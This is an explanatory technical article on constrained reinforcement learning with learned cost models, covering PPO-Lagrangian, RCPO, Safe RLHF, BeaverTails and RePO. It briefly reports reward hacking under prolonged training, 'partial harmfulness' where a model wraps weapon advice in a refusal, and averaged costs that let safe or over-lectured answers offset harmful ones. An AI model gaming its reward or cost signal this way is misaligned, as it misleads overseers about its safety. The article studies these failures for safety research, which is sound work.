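# Learned cost models in constrained reinforcement learning: training a constraint predictor separately from the policy and keeping it out of the reward

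## How a constrained policy optimiser uses a learned cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, within a limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the reward, a number the program receives after each action that measures how well it is doing. The training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. It produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in the current situation. The policy is now usually a neural network.

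A designer may want a robot to reach its goal quickly without hitting people. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed specifying these two aims separately, with a reward for the task, a cost for the hazards, and a budget, which is the highest expected cost that the designer will accept. They gave two objections to the alternative of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision. First, the designer cannot work out the right penalty from a safety requirement without running the training. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that produces safe behaviour by the end of training does not guarantee safe behaviour during training.

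In most research benchmarks the simulator computes the cost exactly, for example as 1 when the robot touches something it shouldn't and 0 otherwise. Outside simulators there is often no formula for the cost, such as how harmful a chatbot's reply is or how reckless a lane change is, although people can usually recognise both. So engineers collect labels and train a cost model, which predicts the cost of a state, an action, a response or a whole episode. Its output stands in for the true cost, the harm that the designer wants to limit. Engineers often then freeze the model, keeping its parameters fixed while the policy trains.

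Ray and his co-authors pointed out that techniques for learning rewards from human data also work for costs. They conjectured that a learned cost would transfer better between tasks, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. They also reported the main objection, which is that a wrong cost function gives an unsafe system, so constraints may only move the specification problem elsewhere. With a learned cost, this becomes a quantitative question of how wrong the cost model can be, and in what way, before staying within the budget is no longer evidence of safety.

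### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward r, one or more costs c, and a budget d for each cost. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end of the task. Write J_R for the expected total reward per episode under the current policy and J_C for the expected total cost, usually with later steps discounted slightly. The problem is then to

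maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

The constraint applies to the average cost per episode. A policy that runs 99 harmless episodes and one with a cost of 10 averages 0.1, which satisfies a budget of 0.1.

Gradient-based training is good at pushing a single objective upwards and bad at respecting side conditions, so the usual approach folds the constraint into the objective:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0.

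This is the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It works as a price on cost. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the λ that makes it as small as possible, and the second half of that comes down to a very simple rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. If the budget is 25 and the policy currently runs up a cost of 40, λ rises by 15η and cost becomes more expensive. If the policy runs up 20, λ falls by 5η. It never goes below zero, because a negative price would reward the policy for doing harm.

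When λ is fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. The term λd is a constant, so the policy maximises the expected total of r − λc. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) builds on this and proves that, with the right λ, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

The learned cost always enters the policy's objective through λ. Keeping it "separate" from the reward means keeping it out of the labels that define reward, the reward model (where the reward is also learned) and the network that estimates future reward.

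### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

The standard algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used training method that limits how far a single update can move the policy, and the Lagrangian version adds the cost term. Ray and his co-authors ran PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline in 2019. It is still a baseline in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark suite whose other baselines include a variant of PPO that counts costs as negative rewards.

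Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out a clean version of the algorithm for underwater robots with a budget on thruster power. Their cost is a simulated physical quantity, in watts. With a cost model in its place, one iteration goes like this:

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, and the program records every state and action.
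2. The environment or a reward model supplies a reward for each step. The cost model supplies a predicted cost ĉ, either for each step or once for the whole episode.
3. Two separate networks, the critics, estimate the future reward and the future cost to expect from each state under the current policy. Comparing what happened with these estimates gives two advantages for each action: A_R, how much better than the policy's average the action did in reward, and A_C, how much more cost than average it brought. The recorded totals then serve as targets for refitting both critics.
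4. PPO updates the policy on A_R − λA_C. Where this number is positive the action becomes more likely, and where it is negative, less likely. PPO stops rewarding further change once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, typically a fifth.
5. The average predicted cost of the batch goes into the rule for λ, and the next iteration starts.

Suppose an action has A_R = 2 and A_C = 0.5. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is 1.5, and the update makes the action more likely. At λ = 5 the combined advantage is −0.5, and the update makes the action less likely, although the reward and the cost model have not changed.

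Implementations differ in small ways. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, updates λ before the policy instead of after it, and divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ. The division keeps the updates from growing huge when λ is large, without changing the relative weight of reward and cost.

The cost model assigns a cost to what has happened, and the cost critic predicts how much cost the model will assign in the future under the current policy. The critic therefore has to keep learning as the policy changes, even when the cost model is frozen.

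The optimiser uses the learned cost twice in this loop, and the two uses are sensitive to different errors. Step 4 uses it to estimate how costly each action is relative to the average, and step 5 uses it to check whether the policy as a whole is over budget. If all episodes in a task have the same length, adding a constant to every score leaves the advantages unchanged but shifts the average used in the λ update. A cost model can therefore identify the costly actions correctly and still cause the optimiser to penalise them too heavily or too lightly.

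Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and his co-authors released, tests the loop with an exact cost. On its 18 constrained tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut the amount by which costs exceeded the budget to about 3% of what unconstrained PPO produced, but it kept only about a quarter of the reward. Much of that loss may be unavoidable under the constraint, since the high scores on these tasks came partly from unsafe shortcuts. But with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, although plain PPO could make the robot walk well.

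Wang and colleagues report better results. Across three vehicles and four tasks, their constrained policy drew the least power in all twelve combinations, 14–65% less than a policy trained on the task alone. It also drew less than a policy trained with a fixed energy bonus in the reward, which in one case increased power use. When a tilting-rotor vehicle was told to hover, adding the bonus raised its power draw from 1,908 to 2,029 watts and lowered its success rate from 71% to 18%. The constrained policy drew 751 watts and succeeded 56% of the time. However, the fixed bonus rewarded small commands to the thrusters, while the constraint acted on actual watts, so part of the gain may come from the better cost signal rather than from the use of a constraint.

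### One critic instead of two

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, which optimises the same Lagrangian with a single critic. RCPO subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at every step and trains the critic on the result, r − λc, so it does not estimate future reward and future cost separately. It still updates λ from the original constraint, measured on completed episodes.

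A critic learns recursively, setting the value of a state equal to the immediate reward or penalty plus the discounted value of the next state. Some constraints, such as a limit on average motor torque, do not decompose that way. RCPO therefore trains the critic on a discounted per-step penalty as a guide and uses λ to enforce the real constraint. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so that each can adapt before the slower ones change much. Under those conditions, Tessler and his co-authors prove that the process converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the guiding penalty also satisfies it. That is a strong assumption, and there is no particular reason to believe it holds for a learned cost.

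The RCPO experiments illustrate the drawbacks of a fixed λ. The task was to keep average torque under 25% on six simulated robots. With λ fixed at 0.1, the HalfCheetah robot used 13.9% torque and earned a reward of −0.4, meaning it barely moved. The same λ left the Swimmer robot at 32.8%, well over the limit. With RCPO's adaptive λ, HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit. The authors call such results "near feasible".

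If value estimates are exact, a single critic trained on r − λc gives the same policy update as separate critics for r and c, for a given policy and λ, because the value of r − λc equals the value of r minus λ times the value of c. In practice, the two designs respond differently when λ changes. With two critics, the new λ takes effect immediately by reweighting the existing estimates, whereas a single critic has to relearn estimates it learned under the old λ. A single critic also combines reward and cost in one estimate. If the cost model becomes inaccurate, the error affects that whole estimate, and an engineer who sees it fall cannot tell whether the task got harder or the predicted cost rose.

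RCPO is still used. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied it with PPO to the climate control of a simulated lettuce greenhouse, where the reward is profit and the cost is the accumulated deviation from acceptable temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. They also added a new network architecture and time-of-day inputs, and report 18.65% less violation and 2.91% more profit than PPO with a fixed penalty. RCPO without these additions cut violations by a similar 19% but lowered profit by 6.3%. The tighter constraint therefore reduced profit, as one would expect, and the additions more than made up the loss.

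### How cost can leak into the reward

Two critics keep the learned cost out of the reward estimate, but there are other ways in. Reward contamination is any route by which cost information alters the reward labels, the reward model or the weight given to reward, other than the intended multiplier term. RCPO's subtraction of λc is that intended term, so on this definition it does not count. These do:

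- Mixed labels: if annotators give one overall verdict on each item, their objections to harm end up in the reward labels, which is why Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm.
- Shared parameters: fitting the cost changes the features that the reward estimate depends on, as can happen in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), where the reward critic and the safety critic sit on one encoder that has to serve both.
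- Training data shaped by the policy: if engineers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's own output, a policy that λ has already pushed away from risky behaviour supplies few examples of it, and the reward model gets worse at judging exactly those cases.
- Mixing inside the optimiser: if the algorithm rescales the combined number r − λc to a standard spread, a batch with widely varying costs shrinks the weight on reward, so *SafeDojo* (2026), a system for training robot-control models, follows the earlier method Constrained GRPO in normalising reward and cost separately before it combines them.

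Freezing the reward model closes the third route, whereas freezing the cost model fixes what a unit of predicted cost means for the whole run. The drawback is that new behaviour is then scored using old labels. Many designers prefer not to freeze the cost model for this reason. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) reports that most methods that learn from human preferences train the cost model and the policy together.

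### When the ranking is right and the numbers are wrong

This separation doesn't help if the cost model is inaccurate. A toy problem shows how much accuracy matters. Each episode consists of a single choice between a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward of 0 and a true cost of 0. The cost budget is 0.1, so the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time.

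Let p be the probability of the risky action and ĉ the cost the model predicts for it. The model correctly predicts zero cost for the safe action. The Lagrangian is p − λ(pĉ − 0.1), where λ is the multiplier and 0.1 is the cost budget. Its derivative with respect to p is 1 − λĉ, so the policy stops changing when λ = 1/ĉ. The multiplier stops changing when the predicted cost equals the budget, pĉ = 0.1, so p = 0.1/ĉ, as long as that is no more than 1. A perfect model has ĉ = 1, so the policy takes the risky action 10% of the time.

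If the model instead scores the risky action at 0.5, the action's share doubles to 20%, and so does the true cost. The multiplier also doubles, from 1 to 2, which offsets the low score in the penalty on each action. But the higher multiplier can't correct the budget check, which uses the same low scores.

If the cost model scores the risky action at 0.08, the constraint never binds, because even a policy that always takes that action has a predicted cost below the budget. λ therefore falls to zero, and the policy takes the risky action every time, causing ten times the permitted harm.

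Errors on the safe action matter too. If the cost model correctly scores the risky action at 1 but scores the safe one at 0.05, the predicted cost is p + 0.05(1 − p), which reaches the limit of 0.1 when p is about 5%. Harmless behaviour then uses about half the budget. If the safe action's score were above 0.1, no policy would satisfy the constraint, and λ would rise until it hit whatever cap the programmer had set.

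| Score for risky action | Score for safe action | Share of risky action | Predicted cost | True cost | λ at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 100% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | about 5% | 0.10 | about 0.05 | about 1.05 |

The ranking of the two actions by danger is right in every row, so all four models would score perfectly on a test of pairwise accuracy. The training log would also look fine, since predicted cost never exceeds the budget. This is miscalibration, where the order is right but the level or scale is wrong. Li and colleagues point out that two sets of costs with identical rankings can have different averages, and a CMDP constrains the average. The usual way of learning from comparisons can easily produce this error, because the probability of preferring one item to another in a Bradley–Terry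 model depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 0.05 to every score therefore fits the labels equally well.

If the error is a uniform change of scale, it is easy to correct by rescaling the budget. For example, when every score is half what it should be, a budget of 0.05 in the model's units brings the share back to 10%. But the designer has to know that the factor is one half, which requires some cases where the true cost is known.

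Even with a perfect cost model, no fixed λ makes the policy in the toy problem take the risky action at the right rate. At λ = 1, the action's net value is zero, so the policy has no reason to prefer taking it 10% of the time to taking it never or always. It should always take the risk when λ is slightly below 1 and never when λ is slightly above 1. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same problem arises in constrained sequential tasks, some of which have an optimal policy that no linear combination of the rewards will induce. This doesn't contradict the zero duality gap, which concerns the best achievable value and doesn't guarantee that training will find a policy that achieves it. The paper's remedy is to give the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and to keep updating λ while the policy is in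 use.

In ordinary training the effect shows up as oscillation. When the policy takes too many risks, λ climbs past 1, the policy becomes more cautious, and λ gradually falls again. The average over a full cycle can be right even though most moments in it are wrong. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* treats this as a control engineering problem. The standard rule adds up past violations, which makes it an "integral" controller, and integral controllers overshoot. The paper's fix adds two terms, one that responds to the size of the current violation and one to how fast cost is rising.

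### How well automatic multipliers do

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of λ matters and whether the automatic rules find a good one. They did 2,480 training runs on eight standard simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. On each task, they first trained policies with λ fixed at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each value. This sweep showed the best reward available at each level of cost. They then compared three options at two cost budgets per task: the best fixed λ from the sweep, the standard update, and the control-engineering version.

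The results were very sensitive to λ, and the best value depended on both the task and the budget. Neither update rule was consistently better. On the four navigation tasks with a budget of 10, the standard rule kept average cost within budget on all four, while the control-style rule went over on three, reaching 27.5 in one case. With a budget of 25, the standard rule went slightly over on three tasks and the control-style rule on one. No method met the budget of 25 on a task where a robot moves to a series of goals.

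These results may understate how well the control-style rule can perform, since Spoor and her co-authors ran it with a single setting and with the rate-of-change term switched off. Even so, users of these methods face the same tuning problem. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that setting the starting value or learning rate for λ too high tends to reduce reward, while setting either too low tends to lead to constraint violations.

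The spread between runs is probably the more worrying result for anyone who plans to deploy a single trained policy. On one running task with a budget of 400, the best fixed λ gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds. Such an average is little help in judging whether a particular policy is safe. Spoor and colleagues mention training against a stricter budget than the real one as a possible way to leave some margin. But all of these runs used exact costs computed by the simulator. A learned cost adds its own errors, and a margin wide enough to cover the optimiser's variation would not make up for a model that predicts 0.08 when the true cost is 1.

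## Safe RLHF and separate human labels for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this design to language models. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model on human preferences. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and PPO trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* added a cost model that learns from separate judgements of harm, and used PPO-Lagrangian to keep the cost model's average output within a set limit.

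In CMDP terms, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state, and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. A finished answer is an episode. The reward model and the cost model are separate networks. Each takes the prompt and the whole answer as input and returns one number.

Two models are useful because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. An answer with planning advice follows the instruction better than a refusal, but it is also far more harmful. An annotator asked which answer is better overall must weigh the help against the harm.

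### Labelling help and harm separately

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that annotators labelled in two stages. They first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and marked the answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A thorough, accurate recipe for methamphetamine ranks high for helpfulness under these rules and also counts as extremely harmful.

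In BeaverTails, the harmlessness ranking depends partly on the safe or unsafe labels. Annotators see these labels while they rank, and the rules require them to place every safe answer above every harmful one. The ranking therefore adds information only when both answers in a pair have the same label, by recording which is worse.

Dai and colleagues tested the benefit of separate labels by also asking annotators for a single overall preference between answers from the first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When the researchers inspected a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

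The gain in agreement from separate labels may not be very robust. In the larger version of BeaverTails, with 361,903 compared pairs, agreement was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as for the mixed label in Safe RLHF. Agreement on the safe or unsafe label was much higher, at 81.68%.

A better argument for separate labels than agreement rates is that an overall verdict mixes an annotator's judgments of help and harm with how they weigh the two. Suppose the verdict follows R − wC, where R is helpfulness, C is harm, and w is how much help the annotator would give up to avoid one unit of harm. If an answer is 3 units more helpful than its rival and 2 units more harmful, an annotator with w = 0.5 prefers it (3 − 1 = 2), and an annotator with w = 2 rejects it (3 − 4 = −1). The dataset then records a disagreement even if they agree completely about the help and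 the harm.

A reward model trained on such verdicts learns some average w, which is the simplest form of reward contamination. If the designer then adds a cost constraint, the policy effectively maximises R − (w + λ)C. When the budget requires a total weight larger than w, this does little damage, because λ settles at a lower value to compensate. When the budget requires a smaller weight, λ falls to zero, its minimum, and the policy stays more cautious than the designer asked for.

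Annotators asked to judge helpfulness and harm separately may still let one judgment influence the other. Dai and colleagues found that annotators had trouble understanding the "artificially decoupled" dimensions, and wrote two guides to help them. But Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between reward scores and safety marks in BeaverTails, which is some evidence that little information about harm got into the reward.

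### Why the cost model needs a zero point

Both models start from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model trains on the helpfulness rankings by minimising

L_R = −E[log σ(R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋))],

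where x is the prompt, y₊ is the more helpful answer and y₋ the less helpful one. The loss is small when the model gives the preferred answer a much higher score.

Rankings are enough for a reward, because PPO only needs scores that place better answers above worse ones. A cost is also compared with a budget, so the level of its scores matters, and rankings don't determine that level. In the toy problem, one constant could be added to every score without changing the rankings. Here the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A model could add 5 to the score of every answer about burglary, subtract 5 from the score of every answer about medicine, and fit the rankings equally well.

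Dai and colleagues therefore gave the cost model a loss with two parts. Let y₁ be the more harmful answer in a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. Then

L_C = −E[log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂))] − E[log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) + log σ(s₂C(x, y₂))].

The first part is the same ranking loss, with more harmful answers getting higher scores. The second part pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret this second part as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of 0. Under this interpretation, the whole loss still follows a Bradley–Terry model.

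For example, suppose annotators marked two answers harmful, one worse than the other. Scores of 3 and 1 give a ranking loss of about 0.13, and so do scores of −1 and −3, because both pairs differ by 2. The second part of the loss, which uses the annotators' marks, is about 0.36 for the first pair and 4.36 for the second, so only this part penalizes the model more for giving harmful answers negative scores.

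In the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) report results for a cost model trained without the second part of the loss, on first-round rankings alone. It correctly predicted 69.5% of harmlessness preferences but only 55.4% of safety marks, the latter barely better than a coin toss. The scores of safe and harmful answers overlapped so much that no single threshold could separate them, as one would expect if each prompt had its own offset. With both parts of the loss, the figures rose to 74.47% and 95.62%. Some of the improvement in ranking is unsurprising, since the annotation rules derive part of the ranking from the marks.

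The harm labels set the zero point of the cost score, but they don't make the score proportional to the amount of harm. The second part of the loss is the standard loss for a classifier that outputs the log-odds of "harmful". A score of 4 can therefore mean that an answer is very harmful, or that it is mildly harmful and the model classifies it as harmful with high confidence. The average score over many answers doesn't measure the share of harmful answers or the total harm. The labels also don't rule out the underestimated costs found in other preference-based models.

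### Training against the two models

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to satisfy C(x, y) ≤ 0. They judged this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead, E[C] ≤ d. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. It can be negative because safe answers have negative costs.

The policy update is the one for PPO-Lagrangian, with two critics and a combined advantage divided by 1 + λ. The rule for λ works on its logarithm:

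ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where J_C is a moving average of the cost model's outputs and α is a step size. This keeps λ positive without any clipping. It also makes λ slow to recover once it has become small. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the budget, λ grows by about 8% per update when it is 1, but by only 0.8% when it is 0.1. After a long safe stretch, the penalty would return slowly if the policy began to produce harmful answers again.

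RLHF also uses a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for drifting from the model it was at the start of the round. Dai and colleagues put half of this penalty in the reward and half in the cost. If it were all in the reward, dividing by 1 + λ would shrink it to a fifth of its strength at λ = 4, just when the policy is changing fastest to avoid harm. Splitting the penalty keeps its strength independent of λ. The penalty contains no information about harm, so it doesn't bring the harm signal into the reward.

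### Three rounds with new models

Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. In each round, the current language model generated three to six answers per prompt, annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new cost model. They then kept both models fixed while training the language model with PPO-Lagrangian. From the second round on, they also red-teamed the latest language model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the data.

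| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Answer pairs with at least one harmful answer | 59% | 38% | 17% |
| Reward model: ranking accuracy | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model: ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model: accuracy on safety marks | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, annotators marked 2.45% of the model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, the original model. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, its Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

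The effect is large, but the evaluation is fairly similar to the training. The same annotators supplied the training labels and the final ratings, so any blind spot they had would affect both. Some of the evaluation prompts also came from the same red-teaming exercise.

The cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell from 95.62% to about 85% as the policy improved and gave fewer obviously harmful answers, and as red-teaming added difficult ones. By the third round, only about 11% of the answers in the compared pairs were harmful. If the test data had the same mix, a model that labeled every answer safe would have scored about 89%, more than the cost model's 85.88%. The cost model can still be useful, since it may catch most of the harmful answers while raising some false alarms. But the accuracy figure doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms, and a budget check has to account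 for both.

Replacing the cost model between rounds helps because the new one can learn from the latest model's mistakes. The first-round model's answer to a question about the ideal murder weapon began and ended with a refusal but described suitable knives and guns in between. Dai and colleagues call this "partial harmfulness" and treat it as an intermediate stage on the way to a safe and helpful model. A cost model trained only on Alpaca-7B's answers would have had less chance to learn that a refusal can come with harmful advice. The third-round model refused the same question without describing any weapons.

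However, new labels are slow to collect. Each round needed about two weeks of annotation and one week of quality control, compared with 10 to 20 hours of training, so the cost model is frozen within a round mostly for practical reasons. Freezing it also limits how long training can safely run. Dai and colleagues warn that continued training against the same models easily leads to reward hacking, where scores rise without any real improvement. They chose which checkpoint to keep from each run using a small human evaluation and a separate pair of scoring models trained on data from all three rounds, so they did not rely on the budget alone to decide when to stop.

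### What the comparisons isolate

Both papers compare the method with versions that lack some part of it. BeaverTails gives the figures, as the share of comparisons with Alpaca-7B that each trained model won according to GPT-4:

| Training method | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| PPO on one mixed label | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, highest probability from 14 harm classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
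| PPO-Lagrangian, average probability from 14 harm classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |

The mixed-label result doesn't isolate the effect of separate training, because the baseline differs from Safe RLHF in three ways: its annotators answered a different question, it used one model instead of two, and it used ordinary PPO with no adaptive λ instead of PPO-Lagrangian. Any of these could explain the gap of 20 points in helpfulness and 14 in harmlessness. A test of separate training alone would keep the separate labels and the optimiser and change only how the models learn from those labels. A test of the labels alone would train on separate and mixed labels for the same answers, with the same fixed weight on harm.

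Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) provide data for the second test in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They collected 166,800 preference annotations from people and AI together, including both separate rankings and single overall preferences. They also graded each harmful answer as minor, moderate or severe. These grades carry more information than a safe or unsafe label, and a cost model could use them to set the scale of its scores as well as the zero. However, the grades are harder to predict. A moderation model they trained on the data classified answers as safe or unsafe with 93% accuracy, but classified only 64% of the severe cases as severe.

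Comparing the cost model with a plain safety classifier helps show how much the cost model matters, because both are used with PPO-Lagrangian. Dai and colleagues also tried a classifier and found that it reduced harm much less. This is probably because a classifier learns whether an answer is harmful but not which of two harmful answers is worse, so it gives the policy little direction when all its answers are bad. However, the BeaverTails version also changed the range of the scores. A probability lies between 0 and 1, while the cost model's scores can go beyond 10 in either direction, so the same λ has a very different effect. Averaging over 14 categories also understates the harm of an answer that is terrible in only one of them. Ji and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the average did worse than the maximum.

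Dai and colleagues most cleanly isolated the effect of updating λ during training by keeping both learned models and training on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on both objectives.

This isolates the effect of adjusting λ during training, at least for one round. An untested fixed weight might still do as well, since the gap between 2 and 5 is wide. Spoor and colleagues used a much finer sweep to map the trade-off on simulated robots. An adaptive λ may also help by being high early on, when half the answers are harmful, and low later, but a designer could get much of that benefit from a planned schedule.

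### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

The weakest part of the design is probably that it constrains the average cost. Suppose 90 of a policy's 100 answers have a cost of −2 and the other 10 have a cost of +10. The average is (−180 + 100)/100 = −0.8. With a budget of 0, the policy satisfies the constraint, so λ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness, even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful.

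Any constraint on an average allows some bad cases, but negative costs make this much worse because each safe answer offsets part of the cost of a harmful one. If safe answers cost 0 instead of −2, the same policy would average +1 and fail the constraint. The policy can even offset more harm by making an already safe answer safer, for example by turning a polite refusal into a lecture. Lowering the budget to −3, as Dai and colleagues did in the later rounds, would rule out this policy, but not one whose 90 safe answers cost −5 each, which averages −3.5.

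Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and propose a remedy, RePO. They replace the cost C with max(C, 0), so safe answers count as zero and cannot offset harmful ones. The policy in the example then has an average rectified cost of +1, and only a policy with no harmful answers reaches zero.

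RePO divides each batch of answers into safe ones, which the cost model scores at or below zero, and harmful ones, which it scores above zero. It trains the policy on reward alone for the safe answers and on (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), as in Safe RLHF, for the harmful ones. After each batch, λ increases in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a cap. That average is never negative, so λ never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that λ is therefore a penalty that keeps rising while violations persist, rather than a true Lagrange multiplier.

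They first showed that the problem occurs in practice. They started with a language model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer, while RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared the methods on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model. SACPO, the other baseline, trains directly on preferences without reinforcement learning.

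| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
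| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF result on Llama3.2-3B illustrates the objection. The average cost was −6.92, far below the limit of 0, but the cost model itself scored almost a quarter of the answers as unsafe.

The cost model's safety rates are inflated for every method that trained on it, because Peng and colleagues used the same released cost model for training and scoring. GPT-4, which judged partly different prompts, rated far fewer answers safe but still ranked RePO first. It rated only 51.16% of the released Safe RLHF model's answers safe, whereas Dai and colleagues reported that 2.45% of their third-round model's answers were harmful. Different prompts and a stricter judge could explain much of that gap, since GPT-4 rated only 23.74% of answers safe for the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Safety rates for these models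 are hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced them.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost alone. It does not seem to isolate that change, because RePO also differs from Safe RLHF in having a λ that can only increase. A Safe RLHF run with a much lower budget would have been a useful control, since it too would have kept λ high for longer.

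RePO also relies more on the zero point. In Safe RLHF, a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores at −0.5 still contributes to the cost advantage, so training still pushes the policy somewhat toward answers that score lower. In RePO, the same answer counts as fully safe, and the policy trains on its helpfulness alone. A harmless answer wrongly marked unsafe, for instance because it contains an alarming keyword, gets the full penalty whenever the policy produces it. The rectified cost solves the averaging problem but assumes that the safe or unsafe decision is right, and in the later rounds of Safe RLHF the cost model got that decision wrong about 15% of the time.

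### Extending the design to images

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the same design to models that answer questions about images. Harm was harder to label here because annotators looked at different parts of the same picture and reached different conclusions, which made a simple safe or unsafe label unreliable. Ji and colleagues instead graded harm as minor, moderate or severe, and added a coefficient to the cost loss that weights the safety labels relative to the rankings.

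The cost model also needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 preference examples, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly, while the cost model ranked 54.5% correctly and classified 66.1% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The cost model's scores rose to 76.6% and 87.8% with 10,000 examples, and levelled off at about 80% and 90% by 30,000. A team that splits a small labelling budget equally between help and harm could therefore get a good reward model and a cost model that ranks pairs little better than chance.

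The ordinary update for λ sometimes made the language model collapse, so Ji and colleagues capped λ. In the training run they describe, λ quickly rose to the cap, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, then oscillated, and finally fell to zero. While λ is at the cap, the method is the same as training with a fixed weight, which may be too small to meet the budget.

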